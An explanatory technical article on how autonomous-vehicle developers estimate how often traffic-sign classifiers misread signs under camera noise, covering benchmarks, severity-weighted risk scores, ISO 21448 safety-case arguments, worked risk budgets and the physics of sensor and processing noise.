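# Estimating how often autonomous vehicles misread traffic signs under sensor noise, and using the estimate in a safety case

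## What is estimated, and what a safety case is

A self-driving vehicle reads traffic signs with cameras to help determine which rules apply. Every camera image contains some random noise, which occasionally causes a misclassification, meaning that the system assigns a sign to the wrong class, such as reading a 20 limit as a 70. A good system does this so rarely that ordinary testing may never reveal a case, but a large fleet passes so many signs that even a very rare error will occur. Developers therefore use statistics to estimate the error rate. They then use the estimate in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use.

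### From camera image to sign label

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Sign reading is a small part of perception and usually has two stages. Detection searches the whole camera image for signs and draws a box around each one. Classification assigns the pixels inside each box to a class from a fixed list. A detector can miss a sign or box an advertisement, and a classifier can assign a real sign to the wrong class. Researchers test the two stages separately. *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, from the Institut für Neuroinformatik, consists of 900 full road images with up to six signs in each. The same institute's German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) tests only classification, using images already cropped to a single sign with a narrow border.

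*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) describes the classifier that won the GTSRB competition, which is a convenient example. Its developers crop the image to the box, resize it to 48 by 48 pixels and adjust the contrast. Each pixel has three colour values, so the input to the neural network is 6,912 numbers. The network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose parameters the developers have fitted to labelled examples. It outputs 43 scores, one per sign class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The competition entry was a committee of several such networks. Noise in the pixels shifts all the scores slightly, and the label changes when a wrong class scores higher than the right one.

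The top score also serves as a rough measure of confidence. When the developers discarded the 1% of test images with a top score below 0.51, the error rate on the rest fell to 0.24%. They had to discard 6.67% of the images, all those with a top score below 0.94, to leave only one misclassification. Many of the errors, but not all, therefore have low scores, and a car that discards an image still has to decide how to respond to the sign.

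Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, describe how they made the GTSRB. They recorded about ten hours of daytime driving in Germany in 2010, at 25 images a second, and labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs. A car that passes a stop sign slowly records hundreds of nearly identical images of it, so they kept exactly 30 images per sign, evenly spaced along the approach, and dropped signs with fewer. They also dropped the rarest classes. That left 51,840 images in 43 classes, of which 12,630 form the test set. They put all 30 images of a sign in the same subset, because a network trained on some of them would classify the others too easily.

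The winning committee classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, and the best human participant 99.22%. Later networks reach roughly 99.7%, but *GLARE* (2022), which presents a dataset of signs in sun glare, notes that such figures are for signs that have already been correctly cropped. The GTSRB is also narrow. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents over a million images from around the world in 454 classes, and warns that high benchmark accuracy may not carry over to real roads.

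### Failure probability

An accuracy figure is a count over one fixed set of images. A failure probability is the chance that a defined failure occurs in one trial, and it needs a statement of where the trials come from. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, whose test cases include a traffic sign classifier, define it this way:

μ = P(X ∈ S) = E[1{X ∈ S}], with X drawn from p

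Here X is a random input, such as an image, drawn from the distribution p, which describes how often each input occurs in actual driving. S is the set of inputs on which the system fails. The indicator 1{X ∈ S} is 1 when X is in S and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over p. The average of the indicator is the fraction of failures. For example, if three draws in a thousand fail, the indicator averages 0.003.

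The failure probability depends heavily on p, the distribution of inputs. Suppose a classifier misreads 1 in 1,000 daylight images and 20 in 1,000 dusk images. If a tenth of its images come at dusk, the failure probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029 per image. In winter, with three tenths at dusk, it rises to 0.0067, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A failure probability therefore belongs to both a system and a distribution of inputs, and a figure quoted without its distribution is incomplete.

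### Per image, per sign, per hour

A trial is one sign encounter, meaning a car's whole approach to a sign, during which the camera takes many images. The GTSRB recordings, for example, contain 2,416 signs in ten hours, or about 240 an hour, and 144,769 images, or about 60 per sign.

Suppose a classifier misreads 1 image in 1,000 on such a drive, and the car adopts whichever label most of the 60 images of a sign received. How often the car gets a sign wrong depends on how the misread images are distributed. They may be scattered independently over all the signs, or they may all belong to a few signs that the classifier misreads in every image.

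| Spread of the errors | Misread images | Misread signs | Time between misread signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, over all signs | 1 in 1,000 (about 14 an hour) | practically none | practically unlimited |
| Concentrated on a few signs | 1 in 1,000 (about 14 an hour) | 1 in 1,000 | about 4 hours |

In the first case, the vote is wrong only if more than half of the 60 images are misread independently, which will not happen in the lifetime of any fleet. In the second case, voting does not help, even though the misreading rate per image is the same.

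Real errors are closer to the second case. The winning GTSRB committee made about 68 errors on the 12,630 test images. Stallkamp and colleagues found that a single right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of these errors, whereas an even spread over the 421 signs in the test set would give about one error for every six signs. The committee misread half of that sign's images, the ones so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly vanished, so a majority vote for that sign is about as likely to be wrong as right.

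Developers therefore choose the trial to suit the hazard. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Its worked examples use a rate per encounter for missed pedestrians, because the hazard arises only when a pedestrian appears, and a rate per hour for lane-keeping failures, because the car has to keep its lane all the time. Signs are more like pedestrians, so a rate per encounter suits them better. Converting that rate into a rate per hour requires only the number of encounters in an hour, but converting a rate per image into a rate per encounter requires knowing how errors cluster, which is much harder to find out.

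### Local and overall failure probability

Much of the research on noise asks about one picture at a time. Take a particular image x of a 20 sign, add random noise drawn from a noise model (the probability distribution assumed for the disturbances), and ask how often the classifier gets the result wrong. That chance is the local failure probability of x. The overall failure probability is the chance of a wrong answer over all the images and conditions met in use. If the noise model is right, the second is the average of the first:

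overall failure probability = E[local failure probability of x], with x drawn from the images met in use

A single bad image can account for most of an average of this kind. In a set of a million images, for example, all but one might have a local failure probability of one in a billion. If the remaining image shows a faded sign against a low sun, and noise flips its label half the time, the overall failure probability is about 5 in 10 million. That is roughly five hundred times the figure for a typical image, and nearly all of it comes from the one bad image. Even very precise local estimates on a hundred good images would therefore reveal almost nothing about the overall rate. Local estimates are still useful because they show how a given image responds to noise, and because they can be combined into an overall estimate if the sample of images is representative and includes the bad ones.

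### Three questions about failure

Asking how probable a failure is comes third in the usual list. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide the testing of safety-critical systems into three tasks. Write x for a disturbance, such as a pattern of pixel noise, and p(x) for its likelihood:

- Falsification: find any x that makes the system fail.
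- Most-likely failure analysis: among all x that make the system fail, find the one with the largest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: compute E[1{x makes the system fail}], the same average as before.

Formal verification addresses the first question by trying to prove that no failing x exists. Such a proof requires access to the system's internals. Corso and colleagues note that engineers can verify small neural networks this way, but that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large. That leaves black-box testing, in which the tester only supplies inputs and observes outputs.

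Another problem with asking whether a failing input exists is that, for random noise, the answer is usually known in advance. The most common noise model, the Gaussian or bell curve, gives every pattern of pixel changes some positive likelihood, including the pattern that turns a 20 into a 70, so a failing input exists for any classifier. Verification avoids this problem by limiting how far each pixel may change, but the proof then covers only disturbances within that limit.

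Knowing the most likely failure helps more, but it can mislead, because many less likely failures can together be more probable. Suppose one noise pattern causes a failure with probability one in a million, while 10,000 other patterns each cause one with probability one in 100 million. The single pattern is 100 times as probable as any other, but the others together are 100 times as probable as it is. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes a related drawback of search methods, which tend to settle on one failure and leave the others unexplored.

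A quantitative risk argument needs the third answer, the failure probability, because probabilistic safety analysis usually defines risk as expected harm, a definition Werling and colleagues cite. Computing expected harm requires knowing how often the harmful event occurs, and a list of failing images, however long, does not give that frequency. Corso and colleagues likewise single out estimating failure probability as the task that matters for acceptance and certification.

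An estimated failure probability is only as reliable as the noise distribution p, whereas a failing image is a fact about the classifier whatever one assumes about noise. Falsification also takes less effort and gives engineers something concrete to repair. Developers have reason to do both, and the work overlaps. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that an estimator has to find failures along the way, so it also yields a failing input and a most likely one. It doesn't prove that no other failures exist.

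Deliberate attacks are a separate problem from sensor noise. The term "adversary" can obscure this, because Corso and colleagues use it for whatever chooses the disturbances, even when those represent weather or sensor noise. A real attacker who puts stickers on a sign, or alters pixels with knowledge of the network, can choose an input that causes a failure even if random noise would produce that input only once in a billion years. A low failure probability under noise is therefore no evidence of security, and a successful attack in a laboratory is weak evidence about how often noise causes failures.

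### The safety case

A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. "Safe" here commonly means the absence of unreasonable risk, so the claim might be that misread speed limits create no unreasonable risk within the vehicle's operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive itself). The argument breaks this claim into smaller, checkable ones. These might be that the car misreads at most a certain fraction of the signs it encounters, that map data catches most of the misreadings, and that the remaining harm stays below the acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk that the developer or an authority treats as tolerable. Evidence supports each smaller claim, and an estimated failure probability is one piece of it.

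A reviewer can challenge either the evidence in such a case or the step from the evidence to the claim. The evidence may be wrong, for instance because the noise model doesn't match the camera. Even if the evidence is sound, it may not support the claim. For example, a rate per image doesn't support a claim about sign encounters.

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant to this work on road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes as reducing the risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic components to an acceptable level. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's specification or performance is inadequate. ISO/PAS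 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers errors and inadequate outputs of AI components in vehicles, and describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to support a safety claim.

ISO 21448 covers misreadings caused by ordinary camera noise, because the camera works and the software runs as written, yet the sign is still misread. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, including attackers who put stickers on signs to cause misreadings.

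Werling and colleagues, who recommend a framework of their own, think the three documents together still fall short for vehicles that don't rely on an attentive driver. They object that ISO 26262 calls for developers to resolve every error they identify, which is impossible for a perception system because more testing always reveals another error. ISO 21448 suggests setting an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle and using it to derive the performance each component must reach, but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already done this derivation. None of the three specifies how rare misread signs must be, so developers have to work that out from the harm a misread sign can do.

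## How a misread sign causes harm, and how rare it must be

The harm a misread sign can do depends first on which signs the system confuses, and an accuracy figure doesn't capture this because it counts every error equally. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) shows two confusions that occurred often in its experiments. The classifier read a 20 limit as a 70, which could send a car down a quiet street at more than three times the permitted speed. It also read a school crossing sign as a cycle crossing sign, which hardly matters because both signs warn drivers to expect people crossing.

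### Weighting errors by their consequences

Gao and colleagues sort every possible confusion into severity levels. Level 0 poses no safety risk, level 1 has minor effects that are unlikely to cause an accident, and level 2 may lead to a serious accident. The GTSRB's 43 classes allow 43 × 42 = 1,806 confusions, and each gets a level. For five of the signs the levels are:

| Level | Confusions among the 60 limit, 120 limit, stop, danger and go right signs |
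| --- | --- |
| 2 | One speed limit read as the other; a speed limit read as stop, or stop as a speed limit |
| 1 | A speed limit read as danger or go right; danger read as a speed limit |
| 0 | Stop read as danger or go right; danger read as stop or go right; go right read as any of the other four |

These levels are judgements, and some are hard to defend. A car that reads a stop sign as "go right" may turn into crossing traffic without stopping, yet this confusion is rated level 0. For a second set of signs, the same researchers put a stop sign read as "front or right" at level 1. Anyone who reuses the table should reassess the entries for their own car.

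To combine severity with frequency, Gao and colleagues adapt failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which the risk of a failure is its probability times its severity. The risk score of a classifier is the sum over all confusions:

risk score = Σ P(i read as j) × S(i, j)

Here P(i read as j) is the share of all test images that show sign i and receive the label j. S(i, j) is a severity score of 0 for level 0, 1 for level 1 and 10 for level 2. A classifier that misread 1% of images, always at level 2, would score 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The researchers tested three standard networks on half of the GTSRB test set, or 6,315 images:

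| Network | Misread images | Level 2 | Level 1 | Risk score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | about 368 | 45 | 155 | 0.096 |
| VGG16 | about 166 | 20 | 62 | 0.041 |
| EfficientNetB0 | about 118 | 17 | 27 | 0.031 |

EfficientNetB0 made 48 fewer errors than VGG16 but only 3 fewer severe ones, so nearly all of its gain in accuracy came from errors that matter less. Its advantage in risk score is 25% when a level 2 error counts 10 times as much as a level 1 error, but would shrink to 16% if it counted 100 times as much. Gao and colleagues use the score to weight each network's vote when several classify a sign together. The score seems good enough for ranking networks, but it doesn't predict injuries, because nobody has measured whether a level 2 error does ten times the harm of a level 1 error.

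In *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023) base the severity of a misread sign on what the car does next. They assign each sign an action, such as going slowly with caution, and price each confusion in thousands of euros, using estimated costs of traffic violations. They treat mistaking a 30 limit for a stop sign as more dangerous than mistaking it for a 15 limit. Confusing two signs that call for the same action carries no penalty.

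Liu and colleagues then use these penalties to choose a label. For each candidate label, their method estimates the average penalty over the worst tenth of outcomes if the car acted on that label, and it selects the label with the lowest average. In simulated approaches to a sign, with coarse and noisy images, the method often selected the construction sign because that sign calls for driving slowly and cautiously. The method raised the share of correct actions by nearly 20% compared with choosing the top-scoring label. A cautious response can make a misreading harmless, which is a reason for a safety case to count wrong actions as well as wrong labels.

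### From a wrong label to a crash

Suppose a self-driving car enters a street with a 20 km/h limit and its classifier reads the sign as 70. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, then raises the target speed to 70 km/h. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches 34 km/h after two seconds and 70 km/h after seven. If it takes half a second to react to an obstacle and then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 5 metres to stop from 20 km/h, 11 metres from 34 km/h and 37 metres from 70 km/h. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the car can stop in time from either of the lower speeds, but not from 70 km/h.

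*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) analyses chains of this kind for automated speed control. A wrong output from perception is an error. The error becomes hazardous behaviour when it makes the vehicle do something it shouldn't, such as accelerating or braking hard without cause. Hazardous behaviour causes harm only under certain conditions, such as when there is an obstacle ahead or a car close behind.

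According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, a momentary error is usually not hazardous, but a pattern of errors over time can be. If a detector misses a stopped car in a single image, the vehicle brakes slightly late and can compensate by braking harder, but if the detector keeps missing it, the vehicle eventually no longer has room to stop. Similarly, if later images correct the 20 read as a 70 within half a second, the vehicle has sped up by less than 4 km/h.

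A misread sign is harder to correct than a missed obstacle, though. The detector can keep checking for an obstacle until the car reaches it, but once a sign is out of view, the car keeps using the limit it has chosen until another sign or another source of information corrects it.

A digital map may hold the correct limit of 20, but the developer has to decide whether the map or the camera prevails when they disagree. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which covers speed limit systems in new cars, includes the principle that real numerical signs should always take precedence over other information in the vehicle. That makes sense at roadworks, where the map is likely to be out of date, but a car that follows the principle strictly will also discard a correct map limit in favour of a misread sign. Developers can catch some misreadings with a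 filter that rejects limits not used in the country, but it wouldn't catch a 20 misread as 70 in Germany, where 70 is an ordinary limit.

Even if the map doesn't help, a slower car in front would prevent the acceleration, because the self-driving car keeps its distance. The obstacle detector may also spot the child early enough to avoid a collision. A driver supervising the system may notice the speed and brake, but a fully self-driving car has no such driver.

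The opposite misreading, a 70 read as a 20, makes the car brake for no visible reason. On an empty road, this only delays the car. If a lorry is close behind, avoiding a crash depends on how quickly its driver reacts and how well its tyres grip.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima classify such conditions by whether they affect what the sensors receive, whether an error leads to harm, or both. Faded paint on a sign only makes a misreading more likely, while ice on the road only makes its consequences worse. Heavy rain does both, so misreadings become more common when they are also more dangerous.

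### How well cars on sale read speed limits

Every new car sold in the European Union since 2024 has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which shows the current speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the car's speed down. The driver can override the system and remains responsible for obeying the limit. The regulation describes it as a best-effort aid and rules out requiring it to be as capable as a self-driving system. The figures below therefore indicate how hard it is to identify the speed limit on real roads, but they don't measure how well self-driving cars do it.

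To be approved, a system must determine the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance on a 400 km test drive, and for at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types (urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways or similar). Each type makes up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the drive is in darkness.

A separate test uses at least three numerical signs that are not in the car's map, and the car must display each limit within two seconds of passing the sign. The requirements leave out most of the hard cases, because they apply only to undamaged, uncovered signs and exclude blinding sunlight and any fog, heavy rain or snow that affects the visibility of signs.

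Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published road tests in June 2026 that score accuracy in another way. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, its team drove three cars a little over 4,500 miles in total and recorded whether each car displayed the correct limit whenever the limit changed. The testers ignored delays of up to two seconds, as Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* explains. They also computed the EU's measure for comparison:

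| Car | Correct, by distance driven | Correct, by change of limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars meet the EU's 90% accuracy requirement, which is measured by distance driven, but the MG ZS got about one in four speed-limit changes wrong and the BMW about one in ten.

The measures diverge because limits last for very different distances. A 100 km trip might have 91 km of motorway under one limit and nine 1 km stretches, each with its own limit. A car that gets the motorway right and three of the stretches wrong is correct for 97% of the distance but only 70% of the limits. Lateness has a similar effect. A car that takes ten seconds to notice a new limit fails that change, but at 50 km/h it has the wrong limit for only about 140 metres.

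The MG ZS had the wrong speed limit for 8.7% of the distance and at 25.7% of the limit changes. If all the wrong distance followed failed changes, the average error lasted for roughly a third of the average distance between changes. The same calculation gives about a sixth for the BMW. Most errors were therefore either on short stretches or soon corrected. A driver may barely notice them, but a self-driving car that acts on the new limit at once will have begun to speed up or brake before the error ends.

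Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has started to score both measures. Under its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), testers drive at least 2,000 km through three to five countries. They count an event whenever the real or displayed limit changes. A car that briefly shows 100 on a road with a steady limit of 50 therefore fails an event, even though the error covers only a tiny part of the distance driven.

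Neither measure reflects how far off a wrong reading is. Thatcham's Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla's wrong limits were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's were much further from the correct figure. By Gao and colleagues' reasoning, the most accurate car in the test could still pose more risk per error than the others.

All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports Thatcham's warning that such readings can cause harsh braking or acceleration when the speed limit system is linked to adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Euro NCAP awards points for cruise control that takes its speed from the displayed limit, and lets carmakers decide whether the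 driver must confirm the new speed first. Without that confirmation, there is one less chance to catch a misreading before the car changes speed.

For a risk estimate, the score by change of limit is the more useful of the two because it is close to a rate per sign encounter. But it isn't a misclassification rate, since a car can also fail a change because of an old map, a missed sign or a slow response. Al-Ani attributed the Tesla's failures partly to poor map data in the countryside and partly to LED signs. Sensor noise may have caused some of the failures, but the published results don't count those separately.

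### From tolerable harm to a test target

An error at one change in ten may be tolerable in an aid that an attentive driver can overrule. A self-driving car needs a far lower error rate, and its developer has to justify that rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO 21448 derives such a rate from a hazard.

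Developers first list hazardous behaviours of the whole vehicle, such as accelerating past the speed limit. They set aside those that people can generally control or that generally do no harm. For each remaining behaviour, they choose a benchmark, such as how often human drivers cause the same kind of accident, and derive an acceptance criterion from it. They then turn the criterion into a validation target, which specifies how much testing is needed and what result would show that the vehicle meets the criterion.

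The standard illustrates this with automatic emergency braking, which occasionally brakes unnecessarily and may cause a rear-end collision. The benchmark is the average distance between rear-end collisions caused by human drivers, calculated by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year. The system must not brake unnecessarily more often than once in that distance. This limit is strict in that most unnecessary braking doesn't cause a collision, but it is also lenient because emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision that humans cause and so has less benefit to offset its own errors.

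ISO 21448 lets developers choose the principle behind the acceptance criterion, and the choice affects the number:

- Under a positive risk balance, the system must prevent more harm than it causes. This could permit a new kind of accident, such as speeding past a school after a misreading, if enough other accidents disappear.
- "As low as reasonably practicable" means reducing risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. The tolerable rate then depends on what improvements are available and at what price.
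- "At least as good as existing systems" takes a comparable system already in use as the minimum, so the criterion tightens as cars improve.

The standard also lists minimal endogenous mortality, a principle that compares the added risk with people's lowest natural death rate. A law can narrow the choice of principle. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that draft safety principles for automated vehicles in Great Britain use a legal standard under which the vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Developers would still have to estimate how often careful and competent drivers crash, because ordinary accident statistics don't list them separately.

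Once there is a criterion, the simplest validation target is a long drive without a single event:

required test time = −ln(α) / A

Here A is the tolerable rate, and α is the accepted chance that a system whose true rate is exactly A passes by luck. The formula holds if events occur independently and at a constant average rate. For a tolerable rate of one event per million hours and α = 5%, it gives about 3 million hours, or about 340 years of continuous driving for one car.

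Developers can shorten the test by splitting the rate into factors. Not every hazardous behaviour leads to harm, so its tolerable rate is higher than the tolerable rate of harm:

tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour = tolerable rate of harm / share of hazardous behaviours that cause harm

ISO 21448 derives this share from three probabilities: that the vehicle is in a situation where harm is possible, that nobody controls the situation, and that the resulting injury is severe enough to count.

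The rate of hazardous behaviour itself also has two parts:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of triggering situations × failure probability in each

The triggering situation for a misread sign is an encounter with a sign. A developer can count these encounters on ordinary roads and estimate the failure probability by other means.

### A worked risk budget

The following example is illustrative, with round numbers that come from no real vehicle. Suppose that:

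- misread signs may cause at most one harmful event per million hours of driving;
- the car encounters 10 safety-relevant signs an hour;
- 1 misreading in 100 causes harm.

The allowed failure probability is then

0.000001 / (10 × 0.01) = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000 per sign encounter. At that rate the car misreads a relevant sign once every 10,000 hours, and one of those misreadings does harm every million hours. For comparison, the BMW in Thatcham's test was wrong at about one change of limit in ten, or roughly 10,000 times as often, although it had a driver to correct it and its errors weren't all misread signs.

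Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Changed assumption | Allowed failure probability per sign encounter |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 relevant signs an hour | 1 in 500,000 |
| One harmful event per 10 million hours | 1 in 1 million |
| Harm in 1 of 10 misreadings | 1 in 1 million |
| Harm in 1 of 10,000 misreadings | 1 in 1,000 |

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles or halves the allowed failure probability, so the least certain input, the share of misreadings that cause harm, affects the result most. Developers can count signs, and the tolerable rate is a decision, however hard to make. The share of misreadings that cause harm depends on speed, traffic, pedestrians, maps and the car's own responses, and a reasonable guess could fall anywhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000. Across that range, the allowed failure probability varies by a factor of 1,000.

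It is hard to show by road testing that harmful misreadings are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that the car misreads at most 1 sign in 100,000, a developer must drive it past about 300,000 signs without a misreading, which takes 30,000 hours. Testing for harm directly would take 3 million hours, and the shorter test can replace it only if we assume that just 1 misreading in 100 does harm. To confirm that share with the same confidence, the developer would have to observe about 300 misreadings, none of them harmful. At one misreading every 10,000 hours, that would also take 3 million hours.

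The saving therefore holds only if the evidence about harm comes from another source, such as feeding deliberate misreadings into a simulated car and counting the crashes. Even then, combining the results lowers confidence. Betschinske and colleagues note that the chances of error add up, so two results at 95% confidence each guarantee only 90% confidence together.

In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) criticise the standard's example for treating these factors as known from field data, as if they were the same for every vehicle. They point out that the factors depend on the system, including its choice of route. A car that mostly uses motorways encounters fewer children, and a car that accelerates gently after a new sign leaves more time for a correction. A developer who takes the 1 in 100 from another car, or keeps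 it after changing the planner, has to show that it still applies.

They also object that the standard's formula leaves out some dependencies between the factors. Suppose a tenth of sign encounters take place in heavy rain, and rain makes both a misreading and harm after a misreading ten times as likely. A developer who averages each factor separately over all weather and multiplies the averages will underestimate the rate of harm by a factor of three.

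Putze and colleagues also object that the example covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. They propose adding up all the known routes to it:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event (the hazard together with conditions in which it can do harm) and H the harm itself. P(B | T) is the probability of B given T. The sum is an upper limit because it counts an accident twice if two routes lead to it at once, but it doesn't cover routes that nobody has identified.

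For misread signs, the sum would have separate terms for a speed limit read too high, a speed limit read too low, and a missed stop sign. The sum also covers every other source of accidents, so misread signs can account for only part of the vehicle's total allowed risk. If the criterion for the whole car were one harmful event per million hours and misread signs were allotted a tenth of that, the allowed failure probability would fall to 1 in a million per encounter.

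Treating different misreadings separately also makes it easier to estimate the share that cause harm. About one in seven of EfficientNetB0's errors was at level 2. If the same proportion held on the road and only level 2 errors did harm, 7 in 100 of them would have to be harmful to match the overall figure of 1 in 100. The allowed probability of a level 2 misreading would then be about 1 in 700,000 per encounter, and confusions between crossing signs would not count towards that limit. A simulation can test what happens when a particular car reads a 20 as a 70 on a residential street, which is much easier than finding the average harm of all possible misreadings.

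## How camera noise turns into misclassification

How often a car reads a 20 sign as a 70 depends on how strongly noise disturbs the image and how much disturbance it takes to change the classifier's output. Camera engineers have measured this noise in detail, but most research on classifiers assumes a simpler kind, which makes the mathematics easier but the resulting probabilities harder to apply to a real camera.

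### Noise in the sensor

Light reaches a camera sensor as separate photons, which release electrons in each pixel. After the exposure, the camera converts the collected charge into a pixel value. Even under steady light, the number of electrons varies at random from one exposure to the next. This variation is called photon noise or shot noise, and *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) describes it as a limit that even a perfect sensor cannot avoid. The electron count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average therefore varies by about 100, or 1%, while a pixel that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%.

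The electronics add read noise, which does not depend on the amount of light. Konnik and Welsh (2014) review its sources in *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*. For example, resetting each pixel before a measurement can add an error of about 50 electrons. Most high-performance sensors reduce this error by reading the pixel after the reset and again after the exposure, then taking the difference.

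Heat also releases electrons, even in complete darkness. This dark current doubles with every 6 to 8°C. If a camera behind a windscreen warms up by 40°C, its dark current grows by a factor of about 30 to 100. Subtracting the average dark current removes most of the effect, but the random variation around that average remains, and it grows by a factor of about 6 to 10.

Fixed-pattern noise comes from small manufacturing differences between pixels. According to Konnik and Welsh, pixels' responses to the same light typically vary by 1 to 2%. Pixels in one column often share an amplifier, so differences between amplifiers appear as stripes. The pattern stays the same from image to image, so averaging many images of a still scene reduces shot noise but not the pattern. But because the pattern is constant, the camera can measure it once and correct for it, and *Noise-Aware Merging of High Dynamic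 Range Image Stacks without Camera Calibration* (2020) notes that camera firmware often does so.

According to *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications* (2020), the dominant noise in a vehicle often comes from the circuitry around the sensor. The sensor's data sheet may not cover all of this noise, so a developer who needs a realistic noise model has to measure the camera as installed.

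The usual model combines these sources in one line:

variance of a pixel = a × signal + b

The signal is the value the pixel would have without noise. The first term is shot noise, and the constant b covers the remaining noise. *FBI-Denoiser* (2021) models shot noise with a Poisson distribution and the rest with a Gaussian. A common simplification treats the total noise as a single Gaussian whose variance depends on the signal. Konnik and Welsh consider a Gaussian acceptable for shot noise above about 1,000 photons, but not in low light.

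Suppose the read noise has a standard deviation of 5 electrons. Its variance is then 25, and the model gives:

| Electrons collected | Variance | Standard deviation | Noise relative to signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10,025 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,025 | 32 | 3% |
| 100 | 125 | 11 | 11% |
| 25 | 50 | 7 | 28% |

At night, a camera can expose for longer, which blurs a sign seen from a moving car, or raise the gain (the ISO setting), which brightens the picture but also amplifies the noise. Amplifying the 100-electron pixel to the brightness of the 10,000-electron one makes its noise 11 times as large as the brighter pixel's. High gain is a sign of the underlying problem, which is a lack of light.

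Both a and b therefore change with the gain. *Practical Deep Raw Image Denoising on Mobile Devices* (2020) separates noise that arises before the amplifier, which the gain multiplies, from noise that arises after it. *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) measures a and b for each ISO setting and colour filter, and fits a curve to cover the settings in between. Using a single noise level for the whole camera leaves out most of this variation.

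### From raw values to a finished image

In the raw sensor values, the noise in one pixel is almost independent of the noise in the next, but the camera's processing makes the noise in nearby pixels correlated. Each pixel of a typical sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. A step called demosaicing estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, so one noisy measurement affects several pixels of the finished image.

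Guo, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?*, measured how demosaicing changes noise by adding independent noise to raw images and then demosaicing them. With a classic method, the correlation between the noise in adjacent pixels rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.43, depending on the colour. The noise in the three colours also became correlated. With a neural network method, the correlation between adjacent pixels was lower, at 0.09 to 0.15, but the noise in the three colours was strongly correlated, at 0.84 to 0.90.

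Later steps alter the noise again. Colour correction amplifies some channels more than others. Noise reduction removes part of the noise and some fine detail. JPEG compression processes the image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) finds less noise after compression than before. The remaining noise can look quite unlike the original. *CFA Bayer image sequence denoising and demosaicking chain* (2018) describes coloured spots several pixels wide in the dark parts of a picture.

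Correlation matters because a classifier combines many pixels. In a patch of 100 pixels on the red border of a speed limit sign, only about 25 measured red, and demosaicing filled in the other red values from those. Averaging 100 independent values would reduce the noise by a factor of 10, but averaging 25 reduces it by only a factor of 5. The patch's average red value is therefore about twice as noisy as we would calculate from single-pixel noise if we treated the pixels as independent.

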